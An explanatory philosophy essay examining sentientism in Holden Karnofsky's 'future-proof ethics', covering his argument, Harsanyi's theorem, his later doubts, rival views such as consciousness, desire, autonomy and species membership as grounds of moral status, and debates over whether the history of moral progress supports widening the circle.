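# Sentientism in Holden Karnofsky's "future-proof ethics"

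## Karnofsky's argument for counting every sentient being

Sentientism is the view that every being able to experience pleasure and suffering counts ethically for its own sake, and that no other being does. Philosophers call this ability sentience, and a being that counts for its own sake a moral patient. For a sentientist, a farm hen is a moral patient if it can suffer, and so is a computer program, if any program ever can. The view goes back to Jeremy Bentham (1747–1832), the English founder of utilitarianism, and its best-known living defender is the philosopher Peter Singer. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky made sentientism one of the three pillars of a way of making ethical decisions designed to still look good after a great deal of moral progress.

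Karnofsky came to the subject as a grant-maker. According to the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell in 2007 and the foundation Open Philanthropy in 2014. A donor choosing between malaria nets and better conditions for hens needs at least an implicit view of how much a hen matters compared with a child.

*Future-proof ethics*, published on 2 February 2022, opened a series of essays on Karnofsky's blog, Cold Takes. He wanted to make ethical choices that would hold up after moral progress, both society's and his own, so that future generations wouldn't find them abhorrent and he would approve of them once he had thought and learned more. He also wanted to explain some priorities that can look odd in effective altruism, the movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, such as its concern for animals and future generations.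 Throughout, he contrasts his approach with "common-sense" ethics, by which he means the instinctive sense of right and wrong that people absorb from those around them.

### The three pillars

Systemization means deriving ethical judgments from a few well-examined principles instead of judging each case by intuition. The main reason to do this is that nobody can check thousands of separate intuitions for prejudice, but one can check a few principles very thoroughly. Karnofsky adds analogies with law and science. Written rules leave less room for a judge's moods, and while anyone can guess roughly how a vase will fall off a desk, the law of gravitation gives far better predictions about unfamiliar cases. The scientific analogy is weaker than the legal one because physicists can test a law by observation, whereas ethical principles can be tested mainly against more intuitions, which are what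 is in doubt.

Thin utilitarianism is Karnofsky's stripped-down version of the doctrine of the greatest good for the greatest number. It holds that enough small benefits can outweigh any harm, and that anyone comparing benefits to different beings must use consistent ethical weights. An ethical weight is the number by which one multiplies a being's gains and losses. So a thin utilitarian can't call it impossible to compare saving one child from drowning with paying for another child's education. Saving the first child could be worth a hundred educations or half of one, but there must be some multiplier that stays the same from one decision to the next.

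Sentientism then determines whose gains and losses are compared. Karnofsky often writes "person" where a philosopher would write "moral patient", and his persons include farm animals, digital people (hypothetical computer programs with humanlike minds) and reinforcement learners (AI systems that learn from rewards). He also uses "sentientism" to cover a variant that would count any being with conscious experience, pleasant or not.

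### The argument in steps

Spread over the essay is an argument that one can set out in five steps:

1. Common-sense ethics has a terrible record. Karnofsky takes his examples from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah: people who followed the intuitions of their day approved of beating wives and children, of plantation slavery, and of laws that kept women from voting. People today form their intuitions in the same way and run the same risk.
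2. Intuitions go wrong for reasons one can name. It is convenient to believe that one's own nation, race or sex is superior. Whatever the neighbours believe tends to feel like plain truth. And people confuse their recoil from someone unfamiliar with a perception that the person is doing wrong, as in the long history of intolerance toward unconventional sexuality.
3. To the extent that moral progress has happened, much of it has consisted in widening the set of beings whose interests count.
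4. A simple, fundamental principle might show how far that set should widen, so that nobody has to wait for each correction in turn.
5. The capacity for pleasure and suffering is the main candidate for such a principle that Karnofsky knows of.

The third step comes from Singer's book *The Expanding Circle*, which Karnofsky quotes at length. Singer cites a Greek tombstone from the fifth century BC on which mourners praise Pythion of Megara for killing seven men and for bringing sorrow to nobody, evidently not counting the men he killed. According to Singer, Plato extended moral concern a little further, arguing that Greeks should not enslave other Greeks or raze their houses in war, though they might do both to non-Greeks. For the last step Karnofsky turns to Bentham, who dismissed whether a creature can reason or talk as the wrong question and asked instead, "Can they suffer?"

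The bad record and the distortions are reasons to distrust intuition and look for principles, but they would favour any simple principle with a respectable history. Only the final step favours sentientism in particular, by claiming that it is the best candidate Karnofsky has found. He mentions in its favour that people have debated it for a long time, and that it rests on very general ideas about what makes an action ethical, which makes it less likely to be a prejudice of the present. He deliberately avoids the argument most people think of first, that pleasure is obviously good and pain obviously bad. He writes that many people don't find this obvious, and that he would be uncomfortable basing big decisions on a system whose greatest strength was that it seemed right to him.

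Karnofsky also suggests why people, himself included, might resist these conclusions. When he examines why it feels strange to prioritize factory-farmed animals over more familiar causes, he worries that he is just avoiding weirdness, or is reluctant to care about creatures very different from himself. That worry is fair, but one could raise it about someone who resists giving rights to plants, too. It can therefore weaken an objection to sentientism, but it doesn't show that moral concern should extend only to sentient beings.

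### Harsanyi's theorem

Thin utilitarianism has firmer backing, in a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Karnofsky comes to it from what he calls other-centered ethics, an ethics that rests as far as possible on the needs and wants of others and not on the preferences of the person acting. In his presentation the theorem needs four assumptions:

1. There is a particular set of beings that matters ethically.
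2. For each of them, some states of the world are better than others.
3. Expected utility describes both what is good for each being and what is good overall. That is, one can put a number on how good each outcome is, and rank gambles by the average of those numbers, weighted by probability.
4. If one state of the world is better for at least one being and worse for none, it is ethically better. Economists call this the Pareto principle.

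Anyone who accepts all four must judge states of the world by the expected value of a weighted sum:

X = U1W1 + U2W2 + ... + UNWN

U1 is the first being's utility, meaning how good the state of the world is for that being. W1 is that being's ethical weight. The formula multiplies each being's utility by its weight and adds up the results for all N beings.

Karnofsky illustrates the reasoning with an example in which Alice has ten apples and Bob has ten pears, and asks whether it would be better for Alice to have ten bananas and Bob ten oranges. The unit of value is the gift of one lemon. Suppose the switch to bananas is worth three lemons to Alice, meaning that she would do equally well with a sure lemon or a one-in-three chance of the switch. Suppose also that the switch to oranges makes Bob worse off by one lemon, and that a lemon for Bob matters ethically twice as much as a lemon for Alice.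 The argument then compares two coin flips. In the first, heads switches only Alice's fruit and tails switches only Bob's. In the second, heads switches both and tails switches neither. Both flips give each person the same half chance of new fruit, so neither person has a reason to prefer one flip, and an ethics based only on what is good for the two of them provides no reason either. The flips are therefore equally good, so the value of switching both must equal the value of switching Alice alone plus the value of switching Bob alone: 3 × 1 + (−1) × 2 = 1, a small improvement. The same reasoning applies to any number of people.

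The second commitment of thin utilitarianism, that enough small benefits outweigh any harm, follows from the same assumptions. *Defending One-Dimensional Ethics* argues for it in a dialogue between a utilitarian and a non-utilitarian version of Karnofsky. A day at the beach for one person is better than a few hours at the beach for another. The second person would rather have those few hours than escape a 1-in-100-million risk of dying young, since anyone who drives three miles to the beach accepts a bigger risk. So the first person's day is also better than removing the second person's risk. But a day for one person is as good as a 1-in-100-million chance of a day for each of 100 million people. Removing the 1-in-100-million probability from both sides of the comparison leads to the conclusion that 100 million days at the beach outweigh a death. The non-utilitarian Karnofsky reluctantly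 accepts each step, then asks whether the utilitarian has begun to sound like the villain of a superhero film.

The theorem does not determine which beings belong in the sum. A being outside the set has no term in the formula, so its suffering doesn't affect the result, however intense it is. Karnofsky gives "all humans in the universe" and "all sentient beings" as two examples of sets one might start from, and the theorem holds for both. Other-centeredness doesn't settle the choice, because applying it requires already knowing who the others are. Sentientism is therefore needed to specify the set. It also affects the weights, which the theorem leaves open too, since Karnofsky would weigh a being's interests by the extent of its sentience.

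Karnofsky considers this gap a problem. He writes that the assumptions about utility seem the hardest to accept, yet he is most inclined to keep them. His anti-utilitarian side thinks the weakest assumptions are two that sound innocent, the Pareto principle and the claim that a definite set of beings matters. It becomes unclear who belongs in that set when one considers computer programs, people who will exist only if we act in a certain way, or a child who could grow into either of two adults with opposite wishes. If the set is infinite, the theorem probably doesn't work at all.

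His case against the Pareto principle concerns promises. Suppose that if Alice breaks a promise to Bob, she ends up with 50 units of utility and he ends up with 10, and if she keeps it, she ends up with 10 and he ends up with 20. In a separate case, they find an object, and no promise is involved. If Alice keeps the object, she ends up with 49.9 and Bob with 10. If Bob keeps it, she ends up with 10.1 and he ends up with 20. Many people would let Alice have the object. But Alice is slightly better off breaking the promise than having the object, and slightly worse off keeping the promise than letting Bob have the object, while Bob is equally well off in each comparison. By the Pareto principle, anyone who would give Alice the object must therefore also approve of her breaking the promise. Some utilitarians accept this and add that broken promises do further damage in real life. Karnofsky is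 more certain that breaking a promise is wrong, other things equal, than he is of any such claim about consequences.

### Who counts, and what is good for them

In a footnote, Karnofsky distinguishes sentientism from hedonism, the theory that a being's life goes well exactly to the extent that it contains more pleasure and less pain. One can believe that only beings capable of pleasure and suffering matter, and also that we should care about what those beings want, not just how they feel. In the formula, sentientism determines which beings get a number from 1 to N, and a theory of well-being determines what each U measures. For example, a woman might rather hear a painful diagnosis than live in comfortable ignorance. Her capacity to suffer makes her a moral patient, but her wish to know can still outweigh the suffering that the knowledge brings.

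Karnofsky leans toward measuring well-being by what someone would want if well informed about the options, and he is not very sympathetic to hedonism. His view therefore avoids some familiar objections, such as that it would recommend drugging everyone into bliss, but it makes sentientism harder to justify. Sentientism follows almost directly from hedonism, because a being without pleasure or suffering would have no well-being to promote. Someone who measures well-being by wants needs to explain why a being with wants but no feelings shouldn't count, and Karnofsky doesn't do so in the footnote.

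### Reservations, then and later

From the start, Karnofsky wrote that he did not "unreservedly endorse" the system. He tends to compromise between it and more conventional ethics. He keeps certain rules regardless of the utilitarian calculation, such as that deceiving people is bad and keeping one's word is good, and he applies utilitarianism only in domains where it doesn't challenge those rules. The leading example is choosing where to donate. His utilitarian self in the dialogue likewise says the method applies mainly to actions that are "good but usually considered optional". But he also wrote in the opening essay that when he departs dramatically from the system, he worries that he is just following the ethics of his time.

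In that essay, Karnofsky promised further pieces on the biggest weaknesses of future-proof ethics and on how to compromise under moral uncertainty (being unsure which ethical view is right). They don't seem to have appeared. The index of Cold Takes lists three later posts from the series: one on the meaning of "moral progress", the beach dialogue, and a dialogue of 29 March 2022 on whether extra lives are as good as prevented deaths. On the blog's *About (+highlights)* page, Karnofsky writes that he is not prioritizing it and does not expect many new pieces, if any. The closest thing to a published critique appeared elsewhere in September 2022. In *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous*, Karnofsky (2022) warned effective altruists against maximizing a good that they can neither define nor measure. The warning bears on how far to push the system, but he does not question the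 choice of sentience as the criterion there.

Karnofsky was franker in a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, where he told the host, Dwarkesh Patel, that he had laid the view out partly so that he could argue against it later. When Patel said he found sentientism reasonable, Karnofsky answered that it "might be the weakest part of the picture". If everyone counts in proportion to how much pain or pleasure they can feel, he said, then it makes no difference whether they are human, nearby, or alive in this millennium, and one runs into "weird dilemmas" that other views avoid. He did not name the dilemmas, and he doubted that he could be convincing yet. In practice, he said, he decides by imagining his conflicting moral views as a group of friends in his head who must strike a deal they can all live with. The philosopher Nick Bostrom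 calls this a moral parliament.

A few months later, in Wiblin and Harris (2023), *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*, Karnofsky said that he regretted the title "Future-proof ethics" and was "less than half into" the utilitarian worldview, though he had moved toward it over the years. He made the strongest case he could for that worldview, including sentientism and what he called radical impartiality among its foundations, and then objected to impartiality. At a minimum, he said, an impartial person must care equally about any two physically identical beings, wherever they are. If there is any chance, however small, that the universe is infinite, then a dollar given to charity will, in expectation, help infinitely many beings and harm infinitely many. The same beings can be listed so that a thousand lose for every one who gains, which makes the gift look terrible, or so that a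 thousand gain for every one who loses, which makes it look excellent. Someone who must care about them all equally has no reason to prefer either list, and so cannot tell whether the gift was good.

Karnofsky's solution is to give up impartiality and give some beings less weight than others, with weights that shrink fast enough to keep the total finite. The weights could depend on distance from an arbitrary centre of the universe, or on the length of the computer program needed to pick out a given being. He conceded that the second method, called UDASSA, makes a being's importance depend on the choice of programming language. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, replied that people still trust induction although nobody has justified it, and might likewise keep trusting impartial ethics. Karnofsky answered that induction has no serious competitor, whereas impartial ethics competes with being a decent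 person without a system, as most people are.

The objection does less damage to sentientism than the conversation suggests. An ethics that counted only humans would face the same infinities in a universe with infinitely many humans. A discount can also leave every sentient being with some weight, though not equal weight. Karnofsky has given up the hope that sentience alone could determine how much each being counts. But sentience could still determine which beings count at all, and in practice he still acts as though animals count. He told Wiblin that he was not about to shut down Open Philanthropy's farm animal programme because of UDASSA.

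## Other answers to the question of who counts

Singer wrote in *Practical Ethics* that sentience is "the only defensible boundary of concern for the interests of others". The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith quotes the line in *Boundaries of Consideration* (2023) as a clear expression of the idea. Many philosophers have drawn the boundary elsewhere, either to include beings that feel neither pleasure nor pain or to exclude beings that feel both.

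### Consciousness without pleasure or pain

A being is conscious if it has any felt experience, even a neutral one. Karnofsky groups sentientism with the view that every conscious being counts, because the two are similar enough for his purposes. Richard Ryder, the animal-rights campaigner who introduced the word "sentientism", also treated the two as one view. He wrote that he could equally have called it "consciousism", but he considered that an even more horrible word.

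In *Sentience and Moral Status*, David Chalmers shows how the two criteria differ by imagining "Vulcans", named after the unemotional aliens of *Star Trek* but more extreme. A Vulcan has conscious experiences as it sees, hears, thinks and acts, but it never feels pleasure, pain, happiness or suffering. It wouldn't eat a good meal for enjoyment, but it may work for years to advance science or help those around it because it judges these things important. If only beings capable of pleasure and suffering count, a Vulcan counts for no more than a cup. Chalmers finds this "near-obviously false". He thinks killing a Vulcan to save an hour's drive would be monstrous, and roughly as bad as killing a human.

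Chalmers backs the intuition with an argument about humans whose pleasures and pains are very faint. If they matter as much as anyone else, it is hard to see how losing the last trace of feeling could take them from full moral status to none. If they matter only a little, then people alive today with muted emotions matter less than people with strong emotions, which he also calls monstrous. A sentientist can answer that the same puzzle arises for consciousness, if experience can fade gradually.

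Declan Smithies, a philosopher who defends the pleasure-and-pain criterion, suggests that Vulcans matter only as a forest does, because of their effects on others. Chalmers replies that killing one would seem just as bad if it affected nobody else. Smithies has a stronger example in a blob on the ocean floor whose only experiences are occasional ones of brightness. The blob is conscious, but nothing seems to go well or badly for it. Chalmers is somewhat inclined to give it partial moral status, though he isn't sure. If he had to exclude it, he would say that a being counts if it has conscious feelings of pleasure or pain, conscious thoughts, or conscious agency. That criterion excludes the blob and includes the Vulcan, but it is a list of conditions, and Karnofsky was looking for one fundamental principle.

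The Vulcan intuition may also be less reliable than it seems. Vulcans plan and talk like people, so it is hard to imagine one losing its life's work without also imagining some disappointment. Karnofsky distrusts case-by-case intuitions, so this reply should appeal to him. But Vulcans still pose a problem for him, because he would measure well-being by informed wants, which Vulcans have. On that theory a Vulcan has a utility, but sentientism leaves it out of the sum.

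### Preferences and desires

A reader commenting on Karnofsky's essay proposed defining "sentient" as able to prefer some states to others, possibly as "a friendly amendment." The reader thought this would avoid some of the deeper puzzles about consciousness and would treat pleasure and pain as preference-like states among others. Karnofsky replied that it seemed reasonable.

How much the amendment changes who counts depends on what preferring involves. If a being must feel something to prefer anything, the amendment changes hardly anything. If preferring only means ranking outcomes and acting on the ranking, then a chess program prefers winning, and systems with no inner life count too. Under thin utilitarianism this is a large change, because enough copies of a program with even a tiny ethical weight could outweigh a child.

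François Kammerer, in *Ethics without sentience*, would welcome the move away from feelings. He assumes that minds consist entirely of ordinary physical processes. Consciousness doesn't seem physical from the inside, so either it doesn't exist or it differs from how it seems. If it doesn't exist, it can't give anyone moral status. In case it does, he gives two arguments against basing moral status on it.

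One argument against sentientism is that there may be no fact of the matter about which animals are conscious. Leonard Dung's *Preserving the Normative Significance of Sentience*, which rejects the argument, illustrates it with rabbits. Suppose that consciousness in humans is the broadcasting of information throughout the brain, as one leading theory holds. A rabbit's brain does something partly similar. The facts may not settle whether it is similar enough, in which case people would have to decide how to use the word "conscious". According to the argument, whether anyone can wrong a rabbit shouldn't depend on that decision.

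Kammerer's second argument concerns how we know that pain is bad. Most people would say they know this just by attending to their own pain. If introspection misleads them about what pain is, they have less reason to trust it about whether pain is bad. Their sense that pain is bad is then at best one strong impression among others, like the ancient Greeks' impression that slavery was acceptable. This weakens Karnofsky's position less than that of most sentientists, because he declined to rest his case on the obvious badness of pain. It does weaken the most natural reason he could still give for singling out pleasure and suffering.

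Kammerer suggests grounding moral status in desire. On this account, an animal's pain is bad because the animal wants it to stop. Researchers can define a desire by what it does, so they can study it without knowing what the animal feels. He expects no sharp boundary, because desires range from the crudest attraction or aversion, which on some views even bacteria have, to a person's desire for something to thrive, accompanied by a desire to go on wanting that. He holds that the more sophisticated desires matter more. Nicolas Delon similarly argues in *Agential value* that things could go well or badly for a being that feels nothing, and that such a being would have moral status.

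In reply, Dung compares cases that differ only in whether someone is conscious. Almost everyone thinks surgery under anaesthesia is far less bad than surgery the patient feels, even if the anaesthetised body reacts to the knife. It is bad if a locked-in patient, who is awake but can't move, is unhappy, but nobody has the same worry about a patient in a coma. Dung also argues that physicalists need to accept only a little indeterminacy about consciousness, and that physicalism gives no reason to think introspection is unreliable about the value of experience in particular. Kammerer replies in *Sentientism Still Under Threat* that this defence has three flaws.

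The first argument may apply to desire too. Kammerer says that a functional definition settles which creatures have desires, even if we don't yet know which they are. But somebody has to choose that definition and decide how crude a mechanism can be and still count as producing a desire, which also looks like a decision about a word. On the other hand, even if Dung is right, that isn't enough for sentientism as Karnofsky needs it, because a complete guide to who counts has to rule out the other candidates. Dung defends the claim that consciousness matters and takes no position on whether anything else does.

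### Agents who cannot be harmed

In *Once More, Without Feeling*, Andreas Mogensen (2025) defends the possibility of a being whose life can't go well or badly, but whom others can still wrong. He calls her Artemis, and she might be an alien or a robot. She reflects on her options, forms reasonably accurate judgments about what is worth doing, and acts on them. Nobody has manipulated her into her values. She never feels joy, sorrow, pleasure or pain. Mogensen holds that nothing can be good for someone who has no feelings about anything, so Artemis has no welfare.

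But people owe each other more than concern for welfare. Someone who secretly adds meat to a vegan housemate's lentil stew, in amounts too small to notice, because he thinks she needs the protein, wrongs her even if he is right. This is true even if she avoids meat for ethical reasons unrelated to her own good. Similarly, it seems about equally wrong to kill someone young or old, happy or depressed, although death deprives some of them of much more than others. Mogensen's explanation is that rational agents, including Artemis, have authority over their own lives. He thinks it would be wrong to kill beings like her to give a hamster a juicy huckleberry.

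Karnofsky's formula can't count Artemis, because a being without welfare has no utility to multiply, however large its ethical weight. But he already keeps rules about honesty and promises outside the formula, and he could add one against overriding autonomous agents. Mogensen thinks welfare and autonomy can each give a being moral status, so hens and babies still count. Welfare also affects what we owe a being. Someone who needs money for food has a claim on our help that someone who wants it for their church lacks, so we might have a duty to leave Artemis alone but no duty to help her.

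### Species, relationships and reciprocity

Bernard Williams (1929–2003), an English moral philosopher, defended the ordinary habit of putting humans first. In "The Human Prejudice", an essay published after his death, he denied that this habit resembles racism. When racists have to justify themselves, they usually rely on a further claim that is false, for instance that the people they despise are less intelligent. Williams thought that someone's being human is by itself a reason to pull her out of a fire. He also thought people can put humans first without believing that humans matter most to the universe. In his view, nothing matters to the universe, but humans matter to one another, and ethics is a human activity. Williams imagined wise, fair-minded and benevolent aliens who conclude that the universe would be better off without us. He thought the only question left for a human being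 would then be which side to be on.

Singer replied that people also ask which side you are on in wars and ethnic conflicts, where they use the question to silence doubters. The point about the universe also proves less than it seems to, because even if only humans practise ethics, they can still care about hens for the hens' sake. Karnofsky doesn't claim a cosmic viewpoint either. He calls himself a "moral quasi-realist", meaning that he looks for the principles we would embrace if we were more thoughtful and better informed. So his disagreement with Williams is over whether we would still be loyal to our species after that kind of reflection.

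Relationships are central for the American philosopher Cora Diamond, a vegetarian herself. In "Eating Meat and Eating People" (1978), she pointed out that we don't eat our dead, even when they died in accidents and the meat would be good. She didn't think respect for anyone's interests explains this. She thought we learn what a human being is partly by growing up among people whom we name, mourn and would never think of eating, and that arguments about the capacity to suffer miss this source of moral concern.

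A sentientist can accept that people learn concern in this way. But a stray dog feels a kick as sharply as a pet does, and if ties decided who counts, a being without ties would have no protection. Karnofsky would also object that relying on ties makes ethics about the helper. For example, he wants to avoid favoring people in San Francisco because he happens to be there.

He takes reciprocity more seriously. He writes that helping others usually works as a kind of long-running exchange, and that this may be part of why ethics exists. People's responses also help show whether one has treated them well. Billions of animals on factory farms can't return a favour, and most will never meet the people who helped them. Contractualists, who base morality on principles that people could agree to, have trouble including such beings. T. M. Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that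 nobody could reasonably reject. Animals can't reject principles, though Scanlon considered letting trustees speak for them. Peter Carruthers concluded in *The Animals Issue* (1992) that animals have no moral standing of their own.

However, babies can't reject principles either, and people born in 2300 can never do anything for us. A contractualist who appoints trustees for them needs a reason not to appoint one for the hen. The natural rule is to give a trustee to anyone for whom things can go badly, but then the ability to reciprocate no longer decides who counts. Karnofsky's own objection is that contractualism and similar theories give little guidance on questions such as where to donate. That may make them less useful to a grant-maker, but it doesn't show that they are wrong about hens.

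### Living things and ecosystems

The widest boundary includes everything alive, or whole ecosystems. In a thought experiment that goes back to the philosopher Richard Routley, the last person on Earth destroys the remaining plants before dying. Many people think this would be wrong, even though nobody would be left to mind. Defenders of life-based views add that a tree has a good of its own, because it can flourish or wither regardless of how anyone feels about it. Chalmers takes seriously the idea that trees have partial moral status. The best sentientist reply is that a tree can be in good or bad condition, as an engine can, without its condition mattering to the tree. Destroying the plants could be ugly, or a sign of bad character, without wronging them. Ecosystems are even harder to treat as moral patients, because a change that keeps a forest stable may kill many of the organisms in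 it.

### Three cases

The criteria differ on a Vulcan, a fetus, and a program that pursues goals without any experience. In the table, "feel" covers both experience in general and pleasure or pain. If a fetus had neutral experiences before it could feel pleasure or pain, it would count earlier under the consciousness criterion.

| What makes a being count | Vulcan | Fetus before it can feel | Fetus after it can feel | Goal-seeking program without experience |
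|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure and suffering | No | No | Yes | No |
| Any conscious experience | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Desire, defined by function | Yes | Only if very crude desires are enough | Probably | Yes |
| Autonomy | Yes | No | No | Only if it can reflect on its goals |
| Being human | No | Yes, if it is already a human being | Yes, if it is already a human being | No |
| Relationships | Depends on its ties | Depends on its ties | Depends on its ties | Depends on its ties |
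| Ability to reciprocate | Yes | No | No | Perhaps, if it can keep agreements |
| Being alive | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Whether sentientism counts a fetus depends on what "capacity" means. An adult in dreamless sleep feels nothing but has a brain that can produce feelings, whereas an early fetus has only the prospect of such a brain. If the prospect were enough, sentientism would draw no line within pregnancy, so the criterion has to refer to an ability that the being already has. The fetus then becomes a moral patient when it becomes able to feel, and scientists disagree about when that is. Being a moral patient wouldn't settle the ethics of abortion, because the fetus's interests can conflict with the pregnant woman's. A utilitarian who counts people who don't exist yet, as Karnofsky is tempted to do, would count the happy life that an early fetus might go on to have even before it can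 feel, but would also count the life of a child who hasn't been conceived.

The program is the hardest case for anyone who grounds moral status in desire. If it runs a warehouse, plans ahead and works around obstacles, it probably has some moral status by Kammerer's standard, if only a little. Mogensen would ask whether it can reflect on its goals and judge whether they are worth pursuing. He also takes seriously the idea that any agent able to do this must have experiences. A mind may need to share information widely among its parts to govern itself, and on some theories that sharing is consciousness. But if autonomy is possible without experience, he worries that excluding such agents would be "a kind of prejudice against the unconscious".

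Chalmers considers "zombies", which resemble humans as closely as possible but have no conscious experience. He would save one human rather than five zombies. But he would kill one chicken rather than a planet of zombies, because he isn't certain enough that zombies don't matter.

### Whether Karnofsky's argument singles out sentience

Karnofsky wanted a simple and general principle that was unlikely to be a prejudice of its time. That gives him good reason to be suspicious of species membership and personal ties, which favour whoever is applying them, and of reciprocity, which favours beings with something to offer. But consciousness and desire are as simple and general as sentience, and they reach at least as far beyond our species. Desire arguably fits other-centered ethics better, since other-centered ethics starts from what others need and want. Philosophers have debated sentience for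 longer, which is some reason to trust it, but much of that debate did not distinguish sentience from consciousness.

Karnofsky's argument also doesn't rule out life as the criterion, which is simple and doesn't flatter humans. The objection is that nothing matters to a plant, and people who favour sentience, consciousness or desire can all accept that. On its own, then, his argument supports a boundary wider than the human species. Combined with this objection, it supports a boundary around beings to whom things can matter, but it doesn't show that things can matter only to beings that feel pleasure or pain. For animals the difference is probably small. Chalmers thinks that pleasure and pain are among the oldest forms of consciousness in evolution, and that most or all conscious animals therefore feel them. The difference could be much larger for AI systems, which he thinks might become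 conscious before they can feel either.

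## Whether moral history supports sentientism

Karnofsky's argument relies on the claim that much of past moral progress consisted of widening the set of beings whose interests count. This history may not support sentientism, either because the changes weren't progress or because they were progress that doesn't lead toward sentience in particular as the criterion for whose interests count.

### Whether "progress" just means agreeing with us

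Many readers of the opening essay thought the argument was circular. People today call the greater acceptance of homosexuality progress, but they are judging the past by present standards, which will always favor the present. Karnofsky replied in *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time* that by progress he means changes the reader considers improvements, not just any changes that happen over time. The reader might consider them improvements because they come closer to an objective truth or because they result from better knowledge and reasoning. He expects most readers to find at least a few such changes in history. If someone sees the acceptance of homosexuality as a random change, he thinks the two of them have a deep disagreement.

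This reply rests on Karnofsky's moral quasi-realism, which he places between two other views. A moral realist thinks there are objective moral truths, and so cares about those rather than what future people will approve of. What Karnofsky calls a "moral super-anti-realist" thinks morality is just the arbitrary taste of a time and place, and that there is nothing interesting to say about improving it. Karnofsky doesn't think morality is objective either, but he still cares what he would conclude after more learning and reflection. He compares this to taste in art, which he believes is subjective even though people can talk meaningfully about great art, and he has a mild wish to make his own taste more highbrow.

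Philosophers already used the term "quasi-realism" for a different view. It holds that nothing is objectively right or wrong and that moral judgments don't express beliefs, but that it is still legitimate to call some of them true. When a commenter pointed this out, Karnofsky replied that he hadn't known of that usage. The commenter thought Karnofsky's view was an ideal observer theory if the principles we would embrace after reflection count as true, and otherwise anti-realism plus a resolve to live by those principles. Karnofsky thought it unimportant whether the principles count as true.

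His reply shows that "progress" can mean more than agreement with the present, since a person can endorse one past change and regret another, but it gives no independent check on the endorsement. A critic discussing the essay on the forum LessWrong compared the method to having a roommate check your maths when your only reason to trust him is that you once checked his. Karnofsky conceded that he couldn't justify every claim from a foundation. He wrote that at some point one can only report how things seem and hope that they seem that way to others.

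Another commenter suggested that this problem can be partly avoided, because judgments about what is correct, or about what works, need not be moral judgments. Defenders of slavery claimed that Africans were mentally inferior, which was false whatever one thinks of slavery. If a moral view loses support because people learn that a belief behind it is false, one can see an improvement without first assuming the new moral view. This argument helps more with slavery than with hens, because a person who learns that hens suffer has corrected a factual mistake but still has to decide whether that suffering matters morally.

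### Values that drift at random

Another commenter on LessWrong made the worry more precise by arguing that even if a society's values had changed entirely at random, the changes would look like progress to its members, because recent values would tend to be closer to their own than older values. The commenter posted a graph of random walks, which are paths where each step goes in a random direction, showing how far each path was from its position at step 10,000.

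Suppose that every step has length 1 and is independent of earlier steps. Steps in different directions partly cancel, so a walk of *k* steps typically ends only √*k* from its start. (The average squared distance is exactly *k*, because each step adds 1 to it.) At step *t*, 10,000 − *t* steps remain, so the path is typically √(10,000 − *t*) from its endpoint.

| Step | Typical distance from the endpoint | Typical distance from the start |
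|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 2,500 | 87 | 50 |
| 5,000 | 71 | 71 |
| 7,500 | 50 | 87 |
| 9,900 | 10 | 99 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 100 |

Someone at the end of the walk would see it as accelerating progress toward good values, because the first 2,500 steps bring it about 13 units closer to its endpoint and the last 2,500 bring it 50 units closer. Someone at the start would see the same walk as a long departure from good values. So neither apparent progress nor its apparent recent acceleration is evidence against drift.

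The commenter thought that norms don't change at random, but that whatever drives the changes may not favour good norms. In a toy model, ideas spread because they sound good, solve practical problems, make people happier, or lead the people who hold them to have more children. In a rich society, how good an idea sounds might come to matter more, and its effect on the number of children might matter less. That could explain why people accept homosexuality now, and the same pressure could later spread a harmful idea that sounds good.

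Karnofsky answered that he had never said today's society was better overall, and that he didn't plan to defer to his future self, who might have been brainwashed. He was asking what a future Holden would think after doing the sorts of things he would expect to lead to progress. The commenter then restated the objection, saying that a process can produce one good change and later a bad one, so a good result doesn't show that the process deserves trust. The commenter would defer to conclusions from a reliable process, but thought it a "wide-open question" whether ordinary cultural change is one, and didn't know which past changes had come from reliable processes.

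I think the restatement leaves Karnofsky's aim intact and weakens his use of history.

One can still ask where careful reflection would lead. The fact that people have come to give moral weight to more beings is no longer much evidence about this on its own, because it also matters why they did so.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel proposed a way to tell drift from progress. In *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?* (2025), he imagines scoring each culture from −1 to +1 on 26 values, such as racial equality or sexual purity. If history tends toward the right values, and the right score for racial equality is +0.8, then cultures near +0.8 should stay close to it, and a culture at −0.6 should climb toward it over the centuries with some relapses. If values drift, cultures should not tend to stay at any particular score, and trends should run in both directions. A commenter noted that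 a random walk with momentum, in which each step tends to continue the last, could also look like an arc. Schwitzgebel agreed, so he thinks it may be better to compare trends between cultures than within one.

He hasn't run the test, which would need a survey of many cultures over centuries. Even a clear trend wouldn't have to be a moral one. Kammerer suggested to Schwitzgebel that it might be capitalism winning out. A reader suggested that large groups that cooperate may outcompete small ones, so that solidarity spreads from clans to tribes to nations to humanity. This would be a problem for a sentientist who wants to extend the trend to animals, because former enemies can trade, fight and vote together, but including hens brings no such advantage.

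Better knowledge seems the most trustworthy cause of moral change, but it may not settle this question. In Philosophical Multicore's *Notes on the possibility of moral progress* (2026), Michael Dickens predicts that new facts will eventually resolve almost all moral disagreements, including those about how to weigh different people's experiences against each other. He makes an exception for the claim that only experiences can be good or bad. He finds it hard to see how this claim could be false, but many people reject it, and he sees no way to resolve the dispute.

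### Gods, ancestors and the dead

The circle has also shrunk in places. The essayist Gwern Branwen collects examples in *The Narrowing Circle*. In Herodotus, the god Pan complains to a messenger that the messenger's city neglects him, and the city makes amends. Families in the ancient Near East and in Rome fed their dead through tubes set into the graves. Today people sell the family estate when the market peaks, courts set aside the conditions in old wills, and few can name their great-grandparents. Europeans also ground Egyptian mummies into paint. Branwen remarks that "there has never been a worse time to be dead", and argues that the expanding-circle thesis "assumes its conclusion" because its defenders call every widening progress and define the circle so that no narrowing counts.

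The natural reply is that people stopped sacrificing to Zeus because they stopped believing in him. Branwen quotes C. S. Lewis making a similar point about witches. Lewis thought that not believing in witches might be a great advance in knowledge, but that people who stop executing witches because they think there aren't any haven't advanced morally. By the same reasoning, someone who stops honouring a god he no longer believes in hasn't become less moral.

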